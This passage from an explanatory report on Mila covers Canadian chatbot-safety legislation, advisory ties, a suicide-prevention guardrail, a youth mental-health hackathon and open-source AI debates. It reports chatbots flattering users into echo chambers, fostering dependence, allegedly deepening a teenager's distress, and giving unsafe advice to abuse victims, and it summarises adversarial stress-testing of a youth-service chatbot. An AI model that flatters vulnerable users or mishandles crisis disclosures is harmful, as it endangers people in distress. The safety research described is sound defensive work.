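*Chatbots and Canada's AI Governance Gap* (Hayes and Linley-Mota, March 2026) said that the remaining barrier to action was political will. On 30 April, the assembly's representatives took their recommendations to Evan Solomon, the AI minister, and Marc Miller, the culture minister (SFU News, *Canadian youth lobby Ottawa for action on AI safety and online harms*, 2026).

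Miller's subject came before Parliament about six weeks later. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* explains that the bill, introduced on 10 June, would impose safety duties on social media and chatbot services. Five days later the Government of Canada (2026) introduced Bill C-36, a proposed privacy law. It would cover inferred information and treat a child's personal information as sensitive, according to WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the Future of Canada’s Federal Private Sector Privacy Law*. The table compares Hayes's proposals with the two bills as the government and WeirFoulds describe them.

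| Hayes's proposal | The government's bills |
|---|---|
| Bring chatbots under online safety law | C-34 covers them |
| Assess risks to children before release | C-34 would make services identify risks and publish safety plans; the government's summary does not mention assessment before release |
| Forbid designs that foster emotional dependence | C-34 would require chatbot services to reduce the risk of "harmful behaviour"; the summary mentions no specific ban |
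| Treat children's data as sensitive and protect inferred data | C-36 would do both |
| Create an independent regulator that can audit companies and handle complaints | A new commission would enforce both laws; the complaints process in the summary applies to social media, not chatbots |

The close resemblance does not prove that Hayes or Mila influenced the bills. On the day the assembly presented its report, Narcity's *Report calls for curbs on addictive AI chatbots* said the government was already working on separate privacy and online harms legislation and was considering whether to include chatbots in a possible age restriction.

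Both bills also have older origins. McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* calls that bill the successor to C-63. Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026) calls the privacy bill the third attempt at reform in six years. Hayes herself notes that C-27 would have classified minors' information as sensitive, so the government could have taken that provision from its own earlier bill.

The government's list of consultations on C-34 includes citizens' assemblies on "protecting youth online" but does not mention Gen(Z)AI or Mila. The evidence supports at most the claim that Hayes's work added to existing pressure for legislation. A stronger claim would need evidence that a draft changed after officials read her brief, or that an official credited the brief.

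C-34 also includes a policy that Hayes did not propose. The government intends to set a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, with exemptions for services that protect children well enough. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) objects that the ban would come first and the exemptions later, if at all. The bill sets no criteria or timetable for exemptions, and the commission that would grant them doesn't yet exist. Millions of Canadians might therefore have to prove their age to services that later receive an exemption.

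By 5 December 2026 a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports a proposal by Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary to delay the age ban until the commission can assess safety plans. She also wants the bill to state that those plans must address addictive design, which Gen(Z)AI's participants had asked to see addressed in chatbots. Miller said he was open to amendments but did not commit to hers. The Liberals have a majority, so the outcome depends largely on him.

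### Policy papers for international bodies

In March 2025, Mila made recommendations to the United Nations for a planned scientific panel on AI. It wanted the panel to have rules that protect its scientific independence, to produce work that policymakers can use, and to limit industry's role.

These aims can conflict. AI companies hold much of the information about the most advanced models, so a panel that keeps them at a distance may lack evidence, while one that relies on them may find it harder to criticise their products. Mila asked for industry's role to be moderated, which could still allow companies to supply information without controlling the conclusions. Mila says in its impact report that it supported the UN's initiative, but does not identify any recommendation that the UN adopted.

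Mila's work on equality is older and has a different focus from the safety debate. In November 2024 it published a report on gender equality and diversity in AI with CEIMIA, another Montreal AI centre. The project belonged to the Global Partnership on AI, an international body, and its authors consulted more than 200 people from over 50 countries. They made four main recommendations:

- encourage inclusive design, including through affirmative action
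- give marginalised groups a meaningful part in AI governance
- require transparency and accountability to prevent harm
- ensure that people can seek justice when AI discriminates against them

Partner organisations then held roundtables in Dar es Salaam and Rio de Janeiro to support regional use of the report. These events are evidence that the report circulated, but not that it changed any law. Prud'homme, who co-leads an international project on this subject, also co-edited Mila's 2023 book with UNESCO.

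### Access to ministers and advisory bodies

Mila's people also advise governments directly. In March 2025, the Canadian government created the Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group, chaired by Bengio, who was then Mila's scientific director. According to *Ottawa shakes up AI advisory group with star researchers and big companies* (Hemmadi, 2025), the group's task was to advise federal policymakers and the new Canadian AI Safety Institute on the risks of AI and how to respond to them.

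The government also reorganised its older Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence. It added executives from companies such as the AI developer Cohere and the retailer Canadian Tire, and asked them to help with AI adoption. The heads of Mila and the two other national institutes kept their seats, so Mila had a place on the business-oriented council while its scientific director led the safety group.

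Catherine Régis co-chairs the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme at CIFAR, which brings international experts together to study AI safety. The position gives her a say in what researchers investigate, and she can draw on their results when she advises lawmakers.

Ministers visit Mila often. Prime Minister Mark Carney and Solomon came in August 2025, and the following month Mila's leaders met federal and Quebec ministers at ALL IN, a large AI conference that Mila co-organises. In December, ministers from Germany and Britain led delegations to the institute during the G7 meetings in Montreal. Mila hosted more than 30 delegations between January and November 2025.

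Much of this contact is about trade and investment. The King and Queen of Sweden brought a business delegation of more than 80 people in November 2025. When Mila joined Carney's mission to the United Arab Emirates, it arranged research partnerships in fields including robotics, energy, language models and AI safety. Such meetings give Mila chances to raise safety, but in its accounts of them, Mila rarely says what it asked a government to do.

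### Can Mila be independent of its funders and partners?

Mila depends on government grants and also earns income from industry contracts. Its 176 partner organisations include companies with an interest in AI policy. An institute in this position might avoid advice that would embarrass a minister or impose costs on a partner. It might do so even without direct pressure, by choosing safer subjects.

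Governments and businesses often fund Mila with the same aim, so money from one does not necessarily offset the influence of the other. Quebec's 2026 grant and many of Mila's company projects, for example, promote AI adoption. Mila's work with the minister on the 2023 campaign for Bill C-27 remains the clearest warning about its ties to government.

Individual advisers can also have conflicts of interest. Joëlle Pineau, a McGill professor and core member of Mila, led Meta's Fundamental AI Research team when she joined the federal safety group. Nugteren was a responsible AI manager at Microsoft while she studied gaps in a European law that applies to companies like Microsoft. Their jobs gave them useful knowledge and were not secret, but such ties are still relevant when judging their work, especially because Mila itself advised the UN to limit industry's influence.

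Another problem is that CIFAR has several roles in this work. It awards research chairs to Mila's professors, runs AI Insights with Mila, helped to fund Gen(Z)AI and houses the programme that Régis co-chairs. Elissa Strome, who oversees the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy at CIFAR, sat on both federal advisory bodies and spoke at Mila's conference. When the same few organisations fund, produce and receive advice, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups.

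Mila's researchers also seem able to criticise those who pay for the work. Hayes blamed major technology companies for harmful designs and described federal law as a patchwork of ageing statutes. Régis called for a more independent AI commissioner, criticising the plans of a government that helps fund Mila.

Mila protects that freedom partly by separating authors' views from its own. Hayes's brief carries a disclaimer that her views do not necessarily represent those of Mila, its directors or its funders. This lets a fellow make demands that a partner company might dislike, but it also means that Mila has not endorsed her proposals, so a government cannot tell from the brief whether the institute's leaders would support them.

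## What safety tools and open-source AI is Mila building?

The AI Safety Studio has so far released one tool, a filter that checks chatbot replies for content that encourages or assists suicide. Mila is also working with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, on software to help organisations run open-source AI on their own machines. Both projects involve giving software away, which is easy to defend for a small safety filter but more contested for powerful models.

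### Why the Studio began with chatbots and mental health

Mila formed the Studio in the summer of 2025 as one of three teams that turn research into usable products, according to University Affairs' *Mila aims to make chatbots safer*. Mila launched it publicly on 10 October, World Mental Health Day. Simona Gandrabur, who leads the Studio, had joined that summer and proposed that it focus on the harm chatbots can do to mental health. "I couldn't not work on this problem," she said in BetaKit's *Mila researchers target “AI psychosis” amid concerns about chatbots’ mental health impact*.

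In Bell's *Why safer GenAI starts with solutions made by youth, for youth*, Gandrabur cites research in Harvard Business Review that found therapy and companionship had become the top uses of generative AI. Chatbots appeal to young people because they are often free, always available and never judgemental. But developers want people to keep talking, so chatbots tend to give answers that users will like. Gandrabur says this can create an "individualized echo chamber" that isolates people further.

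The Studio was also responding to cases such as that of Adam Raine, an American teenager who died by suicide. His family sued OpenAI, alleging that long conversations with its chatbot deepened his distress.

Companies usually try to prevent such harm by giving a chatbot standing instructions or by fine-tuning it (training it further on specialised examples). University Affairs reports that these controls tend to weaken over long use. The Studio therefore builds separate models to check the chatbot's conversations.

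At the launch, Mila (2025) set a one-year goal of releasing guardrails that would detect dangerous conversations, prevent harmful replies and direct users to public health services. It also promised reliability tests, risk-assessment tools and compliance frameworks. Mila said the money came from the "Canadian Institute for Safe AI", apparently the federal Canadian AI Safety Institute, but did not state the amount.

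### What the March 2026 hackathon tested

From 16 to 23 March 2026, Mila held a national hackathon with the telecoms company Bell, the computing company Buzz HPC and Kids Help Phone, a support service for young people. Mila's *Building Safer AI for Youth Mental Health* reports 333 participants in 80 teams. Their work was meant to inform a chatbot that Kids Help Phone was developing.

The organisers set three tasks in Mila's *Championing AI for good* (2026): trying to make a system fail ("adversarial stress-testing"), strengthening its defences ("logic hardening"), and creating synthetic data. Participants had to use artificial conversations because the rules prohibited real personal information. The organisers also wanted safeguards that worked in English and Canadian French.

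In *Guardrail Design for the Kids Help Phone Virtual Assistant*, Lee, Chassé and colleagues had a language model play distressed young people in 10,199 simulated conversations with the service's chatbot. They counted 1,128 failures. In nearly two-thirds of these, the chatbot answered a French message in English. In about a quarter, it treated remarks about wanting everything to stop as ordinary sadness. In the rarest and most serious type of failure, it advised young people who described abuse to talk to an adult at home.

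The team then built a filter for users' messages. Two measures matter in judging it:

- **Recall** is the share of dangerous cases that a filter catches.
- **Precision** is the share of its flags that are correct.

The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The hackathon's example classifier caught fewer than one in ten high-risk cases. The team's system reached 97% recall and an F1 of 0.91 at its best, but no more than 86% and 0.72 on data unlike its training examples. The report gives different scores elsewhere, so the exact numbers are uncertain. The drop is still a reason to be cautious about any filter that developers have tested mainly on synthetic text, including Mila's own.

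### How the Suicide Prevention Guardrail works

Mila released its guardrail in beta on 9 July 2026 with ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit founded in 2025 that develops open-source safety software. The two had signed a partnership at a G7 ministers' meeting in Paris about six weeks earlier. They also plan to work on detecting violent extremism and child sexual exploitation, according to Mila (2026).

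A developer who adds the guardrail to a chatbot would typically use it as follows:

1. The user writes a message, and the chatbot drafts a reply.
2. The developer's software sends the draft to the guardrail before the user can see it. The guardrail processes only this one reply, without the user's message or the earlier conversation.
3. The guardrail classifies the reply as safe or unsafe. It looks for encouragement of suicide or self-harm and for instructions that would assist suicide.
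4. If the guardrail flags the reply, the developer's software can block it, rewrite it or direct the user to a helpline.

The guardrail does not write a safer answer, although its makers hope to add that ability. Mila (2026) also says the tool does not replace crisis support, professional care or human review.

The classifier is a fine-tuned version of BERT, a type of language model that Google introduced in 2018. BERT converts a text into numbers that represent its words in context. Fine-tuning on labelled examples then teaches the model to separate harmful replies from harmless ones. In a standard BERT classifier, a final layer turns the numbers, *h*, into a probability:

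p = σ(w · h + b)

The model learns the values of *w* and *b* during training, and the function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The software flags the reply if *p* reaches a chosen threshold. Developers can adjust the guardrail's tolerance for errors, according to ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail*. This involves the same trade-off as setting the threshold in LawZero's Scientist AI.

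This design needs little computing power. A BERT classifier processes a short text in one pass, whereas a chatbot runs its network again for every word fragment it writes. BERT models are also small, with 110 million and 340 million parameters (the values a network learns in training) in Google's original versions, compared with billions in many chatbots. The guardrail can therefore run on an ordinary processor, without the graphics chips that larger models usually need.

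This simple design leaves the guardrail without context. "Yes, that's a good idea" is harmless in reply to a question about dinner but dangerous in reply to one about suicide, and the guardrail receives the same words in both cases. It also cannot track a conversation that gradually becomes dangerous. Gandrabur told BetaKit that people often talk to a chatbot for months before anything goes wrong. The first release does not yet address these long conversations, which helped motivate the project.

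### How well does it work?

The developers trained the guardrail on synthetic examples and published the prompts behind them so other researchers can reproduce or extend the data. On 1,200 synthetic examples kept out of training, the classifier achieved an F1 of 0.99. On a smaller, handwritten set of indirect and coded cases, its recall was about 0.89, so it missed roughly one dangerous reply in nine.

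The lower figure is probably the better guide to difficult cases. A model can do very well on synthetic test data because the examples resemble those it learned from. ROOST acknowledges that the developers still need to make sure the data works for real chatbot replies. It also says the guardrail consistently catches more suicide assistance than general-purpose filters, but its announcement includes no scores for those filters.

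Later versions are meant to support several languages, longer conversations and users' own messages. The lack of multilingual support matters for a Quebec institute, since the chatbot in the hackathon often failed French speakers.

Anyone may use and modify the guardrail under the Apache 2.0 licence. Ponak's *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* (August 2026) listed the guardrail among ROOST's open models but gave no figures on its use. No chatbot company appears to have announced adopting it.

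Mila's guardrail covers one type of harm, while most open safety models released in 2026 let operators write their own rules in ordinary language. A company that already has a general filter could add Mila's cheaply, but it would need other tools for other risks.

### Why rare dangers produce many false alarms

Even when a filter has a low false-positive rate (the share of harmless replies it wrongly flags), most of its alarms can be false. Suppose a chatbot produces one million replies, of which 100 are dangerous, and the filter catches 90% of the dangerous replies and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms and only 90 correct ones. These figures are illustrative, not measurements of Mila's tool.

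| | Dangerous replies | Harmless replies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags, or about 0.9%, are correct. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would still produce about 1,000 false alarms, and roughly 8% of flags would be correct.

The same problem affects attempts to predict suicide among patients. Psychiatric Times (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly identifies 90% of people at risk and 90% of those not at risk. If 1% of the population is at risk, only 8.3% of its warnings are correct.

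Test sets can hide this problem because they usually contain a much higher share of dangerous cases than ordinary use does. Lompo (2026) tested a similar filter, for young people's messages to a virtual assistant, on 94 conversations, 42 of them high-risk. The filter caught 37 of the 42 and wrongly flagged 8 of the other 52, so 82% of its flags were correct. If only one conversation in a hundred were high-risk and the error rates stayed the same, about 5% of its flags would be correct.

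The harm from a false alarm depends on what the developer does next. Adding a helpline number to a safe reply does little harm. Blocking the reply could stop a young person from getting useful information about depression, and sending every flag to a counsellor could overwhelm a small service.

University Affairs reported that the Studio would review the project after a year by counting correct detections and false positives. The headlines in Mila's *News and Announcements* from 17 September to 10 November 2026 don't mention a review or a second guardrail.

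### The open-source project with Mozilla

Mila and Mozilla began working together on 26 March 2026, and their first project included private memory for AI agents. On 17 September, at the ALL IN conference in Montreal, they announced a larger plan for what Mozilla calls an "open source AI foundation layer". They aim to make existing open models easier to install and use, and don't plan to train a powerful new model.

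The project has two parts. One is a public standard for how the components of an AI system connect, so that an organisation can replace any component with a better one. The other is a working version of the whole system that organisations can install on machines they control. A small manufacturer, for instance, could use it to search its manuals and past project files, draft reports and write code without sending company data elsewhere.

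The partners are trying to make open models easier to adopt. *Mila and Mozilla launch project* (Hemmadi, 2026) explains that leading open models can already do most of what consumers and businesses need, but are harder to adopt than ChatGPT or Claude. Mozilla's research found that 79% of developers who add AI features use open models, but only 53% of teams use them in a finished service.

Mila leads the technical work. Mozilla has committed an initial C$5 million, and the Montreal computing company Hypertec has promised another C$1 million, according to BetaKit's *Mila and Mozilla announce plans to build open-source AI for businesses* (2026). The partners expect to publish working technical standards within six months, or by about March 2027. Hypertec has a commercial interest in the project because its contribution is meant to speed up installations on its own hardware.

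Federal money could soon exceed both contributions. The government has made Mila responsible for the open-source part of AI for All, Canada's national AI strategy. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said federal support would be "in the tens of millions" but would not give a final figure. Pisano confirmed that negotiations were continuing, according to BetaKit's *Mila negotiating new federal funding after being tasked with open-source AI file* (2026). Mila had not announced an agreement in its news headlines as of 10 November.

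### The argument over open-source AI

Pisano has been the clearest advocate of openness among Mila's leaders. According to Mila, when it partnered with ROOST, she objected to a few large companies deciding on AI safety "behind closed doors". In a March statement reproduced in Slashdot's *Mozilla and Mila Team Up On Open Source AI Push* (2026), she called open, trustworthy AI "the higher bar" rather than a compromise on ambition.

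One argument for open guardrails is that independent researchers can test them on their own examples, find the cases they miss and retrain them. With a closed guardrail, researchers usually have to rely on the company's description of it or test the finished product. Open tools also cost less, which helps charities and small companies that cannot build their own.

Another aim is independence from large foreign companies. Mila and Mozilla hoped to explore a Canadian-made set of open software, computing and models, according to BetaKit's *Mila teams up with Mozilla to build open-source AI tools*. An organisation that runs a model itself keeps control of its data, and no supplier can withdraw the service or raise the price of each request. But it may still depend on others for the model, as Thomson Reuters did when it built an internal model on Qwen, which is Chinese. Canada's Cohere releases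 open models, so organisations have a domestic alternative.

The case against openness concerns the most capable models. The 2026 International AI Safety Report acknowledges that open models help research and groups with few resources. But it warns that developers cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a closed model and run it where nobody monitors them. An external guardrail doesn't solve this, because anyone who controls the system can switch it off.

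Bengio takes a similar view. In his 2024 essay for sceptics, he accepted that open source has brought large benefits, but warned that malicious people could adapt a much more capable future system if its weights were public. Mila's guardrail is compatible with this position because it can only classify text and gives a malicious user very little new power.

Larochelle does not appear to have taken a public position on releasing powerful models. He complained about Google's growing reluctance to publish scientific research, but a researcher can publish a method without releasing a dangerous model. His work on removing toxic text from language models addresses part of the problem of misuse of open models, since he and his co-authors tested whether their safeguard survived retraining. Their result applies to toxic language, so it does not show that developers can protect an open model against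 every kind of misuse.

### Does the project have release rules?

Mila and Mozilla do not appear to have published rules on which models are too dangerous to release or include in their package. They promise built-in governance and access controls, but these help an organisation manage its own system. Each organisation will choose its own models and controls, so it could choose weak controls.

Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, worked with other researchers to develop the organization's broader framework for openness. Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* explains that developers can open some parts of a system, such as its code, while keeping others closed. The framework is designed to assess the safety of the whole system, including its safeguards and the setting in which people use it, without prescribing one correct level of openness.

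That approach suits a hospital or manufacturer that wants to run a model responsibly. It is less useful against someone who downloads the weights and discards the rest of the package. For now, Mila's project probably adds little danger, because the models it plans to package are already public. That would change if Mila used the federal money to develop and release a much more capable model of its own. A rule adopted after the release would come too late for that model.
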